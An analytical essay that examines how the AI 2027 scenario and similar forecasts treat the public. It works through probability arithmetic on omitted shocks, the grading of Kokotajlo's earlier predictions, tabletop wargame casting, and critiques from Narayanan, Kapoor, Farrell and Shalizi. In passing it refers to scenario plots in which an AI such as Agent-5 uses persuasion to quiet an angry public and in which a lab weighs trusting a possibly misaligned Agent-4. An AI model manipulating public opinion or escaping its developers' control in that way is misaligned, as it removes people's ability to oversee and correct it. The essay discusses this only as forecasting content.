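*An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* (Yitz, 2025), which a reader posted within days of AI 2027's publication, keeps most of that scenario's technical assumptions but changes the politics, and the intelligence explosion doesn't arrive this decade. A trade war lowers OpenBrain's share price in mid-2025, and a planned purchase of data centres falls through. By the end of that year, people are talking about a second Great Depression, and most AI companies have closed or are in serious trouble. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and engineers at the chipmaker TSMC destroy their factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Replacing it will take more than four years. DeepCent still builds an AI somewhat better than its best researcher, but the copies think too much alike, so thousands of them only triple the speed of research. Without new chips,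 progress is very slow by the end of 2027.

The public has some influence in this version. The film industry and the media turn against AI, gamers are furious with AI companies for taking their graphics chips, and amid growing public hostility the President limits the share of chips that OpenBrain can use. Protesters achieve less than this in most of AI 2027. But by the time the President acts, the factory is gone, and the chip shortage would have slowed OpenBrain anyway. Yitz offered the story as a semi-plausible alternative for people who thought AI 2027 was inevitable, and didn't claim it was the most likely path.

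The AI Futures Project replied that this could happen. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance. Each probably will not happen, so the scenario leaves out all three, even though at least one probably will. The group added that shocks like these were part of why its median dates were later than its modal ones.

### Three shocks at 30%

If the three shocks are independent, they can combine in eight ways.

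| What happens | Number of paths | Chance of each path | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 1 | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Exactly one shock | 3 | 14.7% | 44.1% |
| Exactly two shocks | 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| All three shocks | 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

If three shocks, one of them a market crash, each have an independent 30% chance of happening, the chance of no shock is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. The chance of a market crash and nothing else is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 14.7%. A forecaster who can tell only one of the eight possible stories should tell the one without shocks, because it is more than twice as likely as any other. That story will still be wrong 65.7% of the time, because that is the chance of at least one shock.

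Adding more possible shocks makes this worse. If ten independent shocks each have a 30% chance of happening, the most likely single path still includes none of them, but its probability is only 2.8%. On average, three of the ten would happen.

Most of the disruptions that such a story leaves out would slow AI down, so the story tends to move too fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested thinking of AI 2027 as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning roughly that events would move more slowly in four out of five futures.

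Some disruptions are likely but too small to matter. The analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. The AI Futures Project didn't dispute this, but pointed out that the computing power used to train the largest AI was growing about fourfold every year. At that rate, a company with a fixed budget would lose about six weeks if its costs rose by 17%, and six months if they doubled. The group acknowledged that a recession could do more damage than tariffs. Losing TSMC's factory for four years would be far worse than either.

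### When one shock leads to another

The 65.7% figure assumes that the three shocks are independent. If they always occurred together, the chance of at least one would be only 30%, and the story without shocks would have a 70% chance. If no two ever occurred together, the chance of at least one would be 90%, and the story without shocks would have a 10% chance, compared with 30% for each of the three stories with a single shock. In that case, leaving out every event with a chance below 50% would produce the least likely of the four stories.

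In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, the shocks mostly make one another more likely. Trade disputes cut America off from most Taiwanese chips, so American politicians care less about defending Taiwan, which makes an invasion easier. The invasion then causes a chip shortage, which gives people another reason to resent AI companies. Links like these raise the chance that no shocks happen, but also the chance that they all do. Suppose there is an even chance that the three shocks are linked, so that either all of them happen or none do, and that otherwise they are independent. The path without shocks then has a 52% chance. Yitz's path, which has all three, has a 16% chance, making it the second most likely of the eight.

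One shock can also draw public attention away from another. In Yitz's scenario, hardly anyone outside the tech world is focused on AI in late 2025, because the economy is collapsing. A real depression might distract people from protesting against AI, or it might make them angrier about losing their jobs to it. Neither Yitz nor the AI Futures Project estimated how strong any of these effects would be.

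The group's reply also implied that its median dates allowed for shocks that the story left out. It is hard to tell how much delay the dates included, because the group later admitted that it had barely considered non-technical slowdowns. Its newer forecasts leave out such slowdowns, so readers have to add any delay from a war or a political backlash themselves.

### Public anger depends on what AI does

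A market crash or an invasion of Taiwan could happen even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Public anger about AI is different because it is a response to AI's effects, and an intelligence explosion would presumably give people much more to be angry about. Suppose an intelligence explosion has a 40% chance of happening by some date, and the chance of serious public unrest is 60% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of unrest is then 30% (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1). But in a story about an intelligence explosion, the relevant figure is 60%, so unrest belongs in the story by the AI Futures Project's own rule.

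This is a good objection to the reply, but it is weaker against AI 2027, which includes a backlash in October. The race ending leaves out a backlash that changes the outcome. If an intelligence explosion had an 80% chance of provoking a backlash, and a backlash had a 30% chance of changing the outcome, the chance of both would be 24%. The authors could accept that public anger is very likely and still write the same ending.

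But the public might get several chances, because voters, state attorneys general and OpenBrain's employees could each try something different. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of working, at least one of the three would probably succeed, for the same reason that at least one shock would probably happen. A scenario could show all three failing, and each failure would be believable even though the combination was unlikely.

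The attempts wouldn't really be independent, because secrecy and lack of time would hinder all of them. The race ending's passive public is therefore a much better guess for a fast intelligence explosion than for a slow one.

A story about an intelligence explosion also leaves out any future in which the public prevented it. Suppose that in 20 of 100 possible futures, people restrict training or data centres early enough to stop an explosion in 2027. None of those 20 can appear in a story where the explosion happens, so the public in that story has already missed its earliest chance to stop it. The 60% figure applies only to what people do once AI has begun to transform their lives. By contrast, strong resistance before then is less likely in futures with an explosion, because an explosion is more likely to happen where resistance was weak.

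### What counts as one path

Which path is most likely also depends on how finely the writer divides the future. In the example with three independent shocks, the path with no shocks has a 34.3% chance. If a writer splits that path into three equally likely versions, in which China steals Agent-2 early, late or never, each version has an 11.4% chance. That is less than the 14.7% chance of a market crash and no other shock, so the crash becomes the most likely story although no event's probability has changed. If the writer instead combined every path that contains a shock, the most likely story would be that something goes wrong.

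AI 2027 includes details as specific as approval ratings and monthly research speeds, so the chance of every detail coming true is practically zero. Kokotajlo accepted this in an interview with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The "most likely path" can therefore only mean a broad group of futures that resemble the story, and someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be.

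The idea of a most likely path can still be useful, because people can divide possible futures according to what they want to know. For the argument about passive publics, they only need to separate futures in which public action changes the outcome from those in which it doesn't. The AI Futures Project might reasonably think that public action probably won't change the outcome. But to defend this, it would have to estimate the combined chance of all the ways the public could do so, not just show that each one is unlikely.

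Even when everyone agrees on how to divide up the possibilities, writing one period at a time can miss the most likely path. Suppose there is a 60% chance that Congress ignores AI this spring, followed by ten equally likely outcomes, and a 40% chance that it passes a moratorium, followed by only one. A writer who always chooses the likelier next step has Congress ignore AI and ends up with a story that has a 6% chance, missing the moratorium story, which has a 40% chance. Real choices aren't this lopsided, and AI 2027 went through scrapped drafts and fresh starts, which gave its writers a chance to notice such mistakes.

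### Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021

These calculations are only useful if someone can estimate how the public will react. Kokotajlo tried to do this in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when he published *What 2026 looks like*, which covered 2022 to 2026. He wrote it one year at a time, much as he and his co-authors later wrote AI 2027, and expected reality to diverge quickly from his story.

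His technical predictions did very well. He foresaw the excitement about chatbots, training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a fight between the United States and China over chips, which came two years earlier than he predicted. For 2025, he predicted that developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer in organised groups, much like today's AI agents. He got some details wrong, expecting agents to develop out of AI trained to play games such as Diplomacy and new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024.

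He did worse on politics. In his version of 2024, AI-written propaganda fills American social media, and political campaigns train models to change people's opinions. By 2026, the internet has split into four territories, dominated by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have built a separate "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment systems. Some countries regulate AI propaganda, but the rules are patchy and often poorly enforced.

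Kokotajlo told Collier that his prediction about propaganda had basically been wrong, although he thought it possible that the effect was as large as he had predicted and nobody had noticed. He suggested that he had assumed a trend would continue, and it reversed. In 2021, many tech companies seemed to be left-wing and to be using their moderation rules to influence public debate. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and conservatives to respond by building their own platforms. Instead, such moderation became unfashionable, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and some companies began supporting Donald Trump. Political trends are especially hard to predict this way because the people who dislike them try to reverse them.

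But some of his social predictions were too cautious. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and says the real number is already in the billions. He also predicted, correctly in his view, that AI wouldn't have accelerated economic growth by then. He therefore rejects the criticism that he overestimates how quickly AI spreads through society.

In 2021, Kokotajlo overestimated how much AI propaganda would shape public opinion. In the race ending of AI 2027, AI helps turn an angry country into a contented one within about ten weeks. Agent-5 is vastly more capable than anything available in 2024, so the earlier mistake doesn't prove the scenario wrong, but it is a reason to be less confident about the part in which the public stops objecting.

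### How much the record shows

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were completely right, compared with seven of the 16 for 2024. The grader had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society, but didn't count the two kinds separately and graded mostly by intuition, in only about an hour.

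Narayanan and Kapoor go further and decline to write scenarios of their own. They think social effects are hard to predict, even for someone who knows what the technology can do, because these effects come from complicated interactions between people and technology. In AI as Normal Technology, they call Kokotajlo's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his social ones were wrong overall, even about the direction of change. They report that he conceded this in a podcast discussion with one of them. Most observers didn't foresee AI companions or "AI psychosis", while the widely expected manipulation of elections hasn't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to prepare for surprises instead of relying on predictions.

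Critics of AI 2027 have this problem too. If nobody can predict how society will react to AI, nobody can be confident that a real public would resist it more effectively than the fictional one. Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that AI will spread gradually is also a prediction about society, though not a month-by-month one. Kokotajlo's record is a small sample. Many of his wrong predictions about censorship, propaganda and rival internets depended on the same mistaken idea, so they are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones.

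Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the forecasts of 421 survey respondents with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were less accurate on one hacking test, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

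The forecasters made the opposite mistake about public concern, which they overestimated. At the time of the survey, about 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecaster expected this to reach 2% by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 0.6%. A few forecast more than 5%, some because they thought job losses or fears about AI safety would alarm people. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave advanced AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and they may have assumed that other people would soon share their worries. Still, one year without a major scare is poor evidence about how the public would react to a leak like the one in AI 2027.

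### The grades for AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The group judged most of its non-numerical predictions to be on pace, though the leading American companies were within about two months of one another instead of the predicted three to nine.

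The published assessment mostly graded predictions about what AI could do, how much computing power companies had and how much money they made. It graded none about public opinion. A reader impressed by the grades has good reason to trust the authors more on technology, but has learned almost nothing about whether they can predict how voters will behave.

In the August 2026 grading, the AI Futures Project's biggest error was its forecast of public salience. The group also thought it had probably been wrong about the Chinese government, which in the scenario brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026. Its estimate of how far Chinese models would trail American ones was about right, at six months in the scenario and seven in reality. So far, AI 2027, like the 2021 scenario, has been more accurate about the technology than about how people and governments respond to it.

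Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has bet that AI 2027 will prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. In April 2028 he gets $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the bet is worthwhile only if he is at least about 89% confident. The AI Futures Project member who announced the bet thought these terms were much too generous to Kulveit, and so evidently thought AI 2027 was very unlikely to match the earlier scenario's accuracy.

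Some public reactions are predictable, however. The State of AI Report, an annual review written by investors, forecast a backlash against data centres in the United States. Opposition to them did become a campaign issue, but the report gave itself only partial credit because it had also predicted an effect on the results of the 2026 elections. It predicted the public's anger better than the effects of that anger. The report counts 33 of the 69 forecasts it has graded so far as correct.

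### What an event's absence means

AI 2027 has no market crash, no injunction against OpenBrain and no town that refuses to host a data centre. For each of these events, the authors either thought it was less likely than not, thought it wouldn't make much difference or didn't think of it, and readers often can't tell which. The omissions don't mean that the authors expected a future with no disruptions at all, and their reply to Yitz explains why they didn't.

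Readers learn more about the authors' judgment when a scenario includes a failed attempt at disruption than when it leaves the attempt out. The race ending includes a public backlash that fails, so the authors clearly considered a backlash and judged that it would fail there. The scenario includes no lawsuit by a state attorney general, so readers can't tell whether the authors considered one.

The AI Futures Project's takeaway is that a few company leaders and officials will make the pivotal decisions. A single path is not enough to support this claim, which covers most futures, including many with a market crash, a war or a successful lawsuit. The claim could also hold in those futures, but the story describes only a future in which none of these things happens, so the authors would have to argue for it separately.

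What a scenario leaves out is also a poor guide to what people should do. A state attorney general deciding whether to prepare a case against an AI company shouldn't be discouraged because nobody sues OpenBrain in AI 2027. A case with a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous project would be well worth preparing, even though a story about the most likely path would leave it out.

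## Whether the scenario form favours stories about elites

Leaving out unlikely events can explain why AI 2027 has no market crash, but not why the story follows executives, officials and spies through the events it does include. The scenario form itself might produce this focus. Scenario forecasts follow a small number of actors and put decisions on particular dates, and their writers test them on people who know the AI industry. If these conventions exclude the public, any scenario forecast will make ordinary people look weak, whether or not they are.

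### Few actors and fixed dates

A reader can follow a ten-member committee more easily than 330 million Americans, so the scenes are about the committee. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote about very large groups when they needed to, treating 200,000 copies of Agent-3 as one character and China as one player with a leader and a plan. Voters are harder to treat as a unit than copies of an AI, but novelists have managed it with strikers. Émile Zola's *Germinal* (1885) tells the story of a mass strike by miners mostly through one family and the newcomer who organises them. A scenario could follow a union organiser or a state attorney general in the same way, for a paragraph a month.

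Monthly entries favour events that happen quickly. A committee can vote in October, and the November entry can describe the consequences. A two-year lawsuit would span 24 entries, with little to report except that the case is still pending. Slow changes of opinion are even harder to fit in, because they don't happen in any single month. Still, publics and courts also make decisions on particular days. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June 1952, and New Brunswick's council blocked its data centre in a single vote. A scenario writer could have used events like these.

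The short timeline probably matters more than the monthly format. A campaign like the one in Cerrillos, which took five years to change one Google project, can't fit between mid-2025 and a superintelligence in December 2027. The timeline follows from the scenario's forecast of how fast AI will improve, and a slower forecast would leave room for such a campaign.

### Who sits at the table

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises could exclude the public more directly, because a group without a player can't surprise the other players. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* gives the US President, China and the chief executive of a leading AI company as examples of roles. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, describes a session with about a dozen people. Adler played the AI, others played the President and his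 Chief of Staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Other sessions have had players for Europe and the leading companies. Nobody in these accounts plays voters, a judge or a union.

The listed roles don't fill every seat in a game of up to 14 players, and a facilitator can announce a protest or a court ruling without assigning a player to the protesters or the court. But the public then does what the facilitator expects, whereas a player who had to keep union members happy would look for a way to win.

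Adler says the players' characters all had influence over AI development and its effects. Choosing roles this way makes sense for a four-hour game, but it weakens the exercises as evidence, because the organisers decide beforehand who has influence and the game explores what those people do with it. Running it 25 times can teach the organisers a lot about how presidents and chief executives might behave, but almost nothing about whether it was right to leave out the unions.

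A designer might object that one person can't play the public, because that player could call a general strike and everybody would obey. The man who played the AI safety community had the same problem, since its researchers and campaigners often disagree. Dice could solve this if the player had to roll for turnout after calling a strike, with better odds after a leak.

Time would be a bigger difficulty. Each 30-minute round covers a few months. If a round covers three months, a movement that needs two years to organise would take eight rounds, or four hours. That would fill the whole session and leave no time to explain the rules.

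Other organisations cast their games in a similar way. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players recommend a course of action to the President under a simulated National Security Advisor. They first learn that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then an American company that claims to have reached it asks for government support. *No Man's Land*, a game from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, gives eight players leading roles in AI companies, politics and defence. The public matters in that game as a danger for the players to avoid, since voters may remove the president before he can keep his promise to fire every federal worker within four years.

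*AGI animals wargame* describes an exercise that did include campaigners. In Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement tested their usual tactics against an AGI crisis. Great-power moves and threats to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. Mass mobilisation struggled under political crackdowns, and governments facing a possible war worried more about unrest than about animals. This supports *AI 2027*, since it suggests that including campaigners doesn't guarantee them influence. But few governments would ever put animal welfare ahead of a war, and voters defending their own jobs might do better. The result may also reflect the choice to include crackdowns and food shortages in the game.

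The AI Futures Project wants millions of people to play the online version of its game, with language models filling the other roles. If the online version has the same roles as the original, members of the public will be able to play the President.

### Who writes and reviews the stories

In describing who commented on AI 2027, the AI Futures Project singles out specialists in AI governance and technical AI work. These readers would probably spot a wrong figure for computing power sooner than a wrong guess about what a union would do. Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasting in general relies on too few disciplines, and they want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They would add econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and complex systems researchers, but their list doesn't include labour lawyers, sociologists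 of protest or organisers.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives a reason why this might matter. It argues that people who disagree about whether AGI will transform society mostly disagree about history and technological change, and that technical knowledge can't settle such questions. The paper came out three months before AI 2027, so it isn't a response to that scenario.

One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he noticed that coal extraction doubled at regular intervals and turned this into a law of accelerating progress. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. This doesn't show that AI 2027 is wrong, because AI 2027 extrapolates measures of AI itself. But Adams also had a measured trend, and he was wrong about what it implied for everything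 else.

According to Fisher and Severini, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. This is a claim about people, and AI researchers have no special authority on whether it is true. A writer who accepts it has largely settled the public's role before the story begins, because competition will override whatever voters want. AI 2027 relies on a similar assumption whenever fear of DeepCent decides an argument. Its version is more modest than Vinge's, because it gives probabilities instead of declaring the outcome inevitable.

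### Farrell and Shalizi on institutions

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticise the whole genre. They say that writers of "speculative non-fiction" treat AGI as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave pure progress behind. Their examples include the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI "our Philosopher's Stone". They think the genre is more likely to confuse smart people than to guide public action, and that its futures aren't strange enough. They expect the real future to come from flawed, complicated technologies colliding with flawed, complicated societies.

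In AI 2027, Congress, the courts and the unions fade away, while the White House and OpenBrain's chain of command keep working remarkably well. Ten people vote, and a company with the most powerful machine in history promptly carries out their decision. The institutions that fade are mostly those through which everyone else might have acted. The AI Futures Project's explanation is that Congress and the courts are slow and poorly informed, but large companies and presidential administrations are also known for delay and confusion.

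Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, based on a talk to Italian political scientists, explains where the public would fit in. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects society to take a long time to absorb new technology, but he attributes much of the delay to political struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. On this view, public resistance helps slow the spread of a technology, and a story that leaves it out will show change happening too fast. Farrell also compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which process huge amounts of information and can operate without regard for the people they affect. People have spent two centuries learning to restrain those systems, with mixed success.

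His argument has the same weakness as the normal technology view, since a struggle over how hospitals and employers use AI doesn't slow research inside OpenBrain. He also admits that the social sciences aren't nearly ready to explain what AI will do to society. He and Shalizi recommend studying the consequences as they happen, which is a reasonable programme for a university but would help very little if the public had two months to act.

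In his talk, Farrell cites the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, who think that algorithms increasingly bring political groups together in improvised ways, with less help from parties and established movements. This idea could change how scenarios depict the public. In AI 2027, the public marches, answers pollsters and complains to Congress, much as it would have done in 1975. A public that organises through algorithms might form or break up faster than the scenario depicts.

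### The AI Futures Project's own criteria

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone with a plan for AI write a plausible story in which the plan works. The writer should keep asking what happens next. If a politician promises to retrain office workers for manual jobs, for example, what happens when AI learns those jobs too? The writer should also ask whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given its limits and what the others are doing. If an actor misses an obvious opportunity, the writer should explain why.

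The project team has caught its own mistakes this way. While drafting an agreement between America and China to pause AI, the team noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so it added an earlier crash programme to develop it.

AI 2027 does less well on the equilibrium test. No presidential candidate takes the popular position of stopping AI, and nobody unites OpenBrain's rivals with the voters who dislike it. By the project's own standard, AI 2027 should have explained why ambitious politicians miss these opportunities.

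The equilibrium test also makes it harder for a scenario to include action by the public than action by a president. A president who sees an advantage can act alone, but a worker who asks what best serves her interests will usually stay at home, because one more marcher changes almost nothing and she would lose a day's pay. If every worker reasons this way, nobody marches, and that outcome is an equilibrium. Applied strictly, the test would rule out most of the mass movements in history.

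A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raised the related problem that leaders such as Trump often act on ego or whim. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he didn't think the world was really in equilibrium. He uses the question to check plans that need a major actor to defy its own incentives, and he would accept such a plan if someone could argue that the actor really would do so. The same allowance should cover a public that acts out of anger or solidarity. Another commenter wanted scenarios to state who can act, when, and what they would give up by doing so. By that standard, "immense public pressure" wouldn't adequately explain the vote that saves humanity.

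Testing policies against one scenario can also let its omissions distort the results. The AI Futures Project uses AI 2027 to argue that making developers legally liable for harm wouldn't solve the main problem. By the time OpenBrain has to choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead, it is hard to see what liability would do. This is convincing if AI 2027 is right about the courts, but if it understates their influence, the test will make a useful law look ineffective. The project accepts that critics can dispute the scenario, and warns that relying too much on one story may be the biggest risk of the method. It recommends policies that would work in many different futures.

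### Why Narayanan and Kapoor won't write one

Narayanan and Kapoor refused to answer AI 2027 with a scenario of their own because they think this kind of forecasting only makes sense to people who already share the other side's worldview. They say they are concrete where they think they can be, which doesn't include the social effects of AI in a particular month.

The refusal makes Narayanan and Kapoor's view hard to check. AI 2027 gives specific quantities and dates, so its errors can be measured, and its team has published them. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to slow diffusion if AI has changed society little by 2030, or to the unpredictability of social effects if it has changed society a great deal in ways nobody foresaw. Their joint statement with the AI 2027 team included a dated claim about what AI would be able to do, but little about how institutions will respond.

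Narayanan and Kapoor could make their view easier to check without writing a story. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, and they could publish a predicted range for that share in each of the next five years. A slow rise would support their view, while a jump to 60% in one year would count against it.

The scenario form is biased against gradual change, because a scenario needs events to hold its readers and gradual change provides few of them. A month-by-month story of AI as a normal technology would be dull. Its entry for March 2027 might report that a hospital's purchasing committee had postponed a decision until May.

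### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sociologists use the term performativity when a description can help bring about what it describes. Donald MacKenzie gives a well-known example from finance in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). In 1973, economists published a formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Market prices often differed from the formula's prices at first, but moved closer to them after traders began using it. The fit worsened again after the 1987 crash.

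A forecast of public failure could work similarly. Suppose the chance that public pressure stops a dangerous project is 15% plus half of whatever chance a famous forecaster publishes. If she publishes 10%, the real chance becomes 20%, and if she publishes 50%, it becomes 40%. Only a forecast of 30% would match the real chance.

If a forecast influences people's behaviour strongly enough, either of two different forecasts can turn out to be accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that people who expect to fail mostly stay at home, which makes the chance of success 10%, and that people who expect a real contest turn out in large numbers, which makes it 60%. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy then has no reason to prefer either number, although the 60% forecast is much better for the world. Nobody knows whether AI 2027 has anything like this much influence.

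The same forecast can affect readers in opposite ways. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to develop it first. An official who reads that a two-month lead decides the future may try to speed up development. One voter may read the same story and conclude that protesting is pointless, while another may call a senator.

### What the story did to its readers

AI 2027 made the AI Futures Project famous, but Gallup's polling shows little sign that it taught the wider public to see AI as urgent. Fifteen months after publication, still very few respondents named AI as the country's most important problem.

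Americans did become more hostile to AI over that period, though they had plenty of reasons that didn't depend on having read a scenario. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes the revolt against data centres to local complaints such as electricity bills, and reports that Republicans and AI executives were in "full panic mode" because they couldn't find a message to change people's minds. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats the local fights as an outlet for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life.

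The data centre campaigns also count against the idea that elite-centred stories have taught Americans to be passive. But most of the protesters had probably never read AI 2027, so their behaviour is weak evidence of its effect on readers. A few hundred potential organisers could have given up after reading the race ending without changing any national poll. Researchers could learn more from an experiment that gave some people the race ending and others a version in which Congress stops OpenBrain, then checked a month later who had contacted a representative.

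The AI Futures Project itself mentions the psychological finding that people tend to judge an event more likely if they can easily imagine it. This makes some effect on readers plausible. After reading AI 2027, it is easier to imagine a committee voting six to four than a judge stopping Agent-4, because the story depicts only the vote.

In the AI Futures Project's comments, Kokotajlo said his first priority was being correct, his second was explaining ideas clearly to a wide audience, and reaching powerful groups was "maybe third". When a reader urged him to try TikTok and start an advocacy group, he replied that TikTok felt "lowbrow" and wasn't the right audience, and that other people would be better at advocacy. He is probably right about his own skills, but without TikTok, the wide audience he wants is missing many of the young adults who have turned most sharply against AI.

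### Stories with a larger public

The scenario form can include an active public. Kokotajlo wrote a scenario with one in 2021, *What 2026 looks like*, using much the same method. Its predictions about people's political behaviour were among his least accurate. He may have learned to say less about the public, which would be sensible for a forecaster who expects people to grade him.

Other writers gave the public more influence but made weaker claims about the future. Neither Yitz's story nor CFG's diplomacy scenario is presented as the most likely future. *AI Pathways* includes a future that relies on "bottom-up coordination", with decentralised and democratic development of defensive technologies. This scenario explores what would happen if people chose that path, so it wouldn't be wrong if they chose another.

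The British government's science office, GO-Science, avoids a single storyline. For its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, it commissioned research on how members of the public saw its five scenarios, which let them comment on the scenarios but gave them no say in the events described. The updated *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. If each uncertainty had only two possible outcomes, there would be 64 combinations, so even this method leaves most of them out. GO-Science also assumes that the British government adopts no new policies, because officials are meant to test their own ideas against the scenarios. As a result, British voters can't change these futures through their own government, even though the format doesn't present a most likely path.

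In these examples, the scenarios that give the public a larger role tend to be less precise about what will happen. One reason is that forecasters have long series of data on computing power and test scores, but nothing as good on how public anger leads to legislation. A scenario writer could still estimate, for example, a 20% chance that a judge halts a merger of data centres within 60 days, and readers could later check whether that happened. Such estimates would be rough, as was the estimate that superintelligence would take a year.

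### Form, authors or worldview

Plan A is the clearest test, because the AI Futures Project wrote it as a recommendation and didn't have to follow the most likely path. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without "decisive action on the part of the US and Chinese governments". In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a wise president who proposes a deal after several frightening AI releases. Most other countries later join it as observers without a real vote. Voters respond to job losses with a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The political will for ambitious reforms comes largely from trustworthy AI forecasters that advise voters, politicians and the media.

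In Alexander's account, a president who understands the problem takes the decisive step. The project could have given America's extra foresight to anyone, and could instead have described a mass movement that forced a reluctant president to negotiate. About a million people rallied in New York against nuclear weapons in June 1982, and five years later Ronald Reagan signed a treaty eliminating a class of them. Historians still argue about how much the movement contributed, but it would have been a respectable model for a hopeful story.

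This suggests that the bias comes more from the writers' view of politics than from the form. They seem to think that well-informed people at the top decide the big questions, and that the public mostly makes those decisions easier or harder. Their backgrounds in AI research and forecasting may have encouraged this view but don't fully explain it. The Centre for Future Generations consulted experts in advanced AI and exchanged ideas with the AI 2027 team, yet it wrote a scenario in which a popular movement matters. The form makes the bias somewhat worse, since monthly entries suit votes and leaks better than slow campaigns.

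The view may also be correct, at least for an intelligence explosion that lasts a year. The AI Futures Project could easily test it at its next exercise by having one player act as a national union and another as an angry Congress, and starting the game early enough for them to act.
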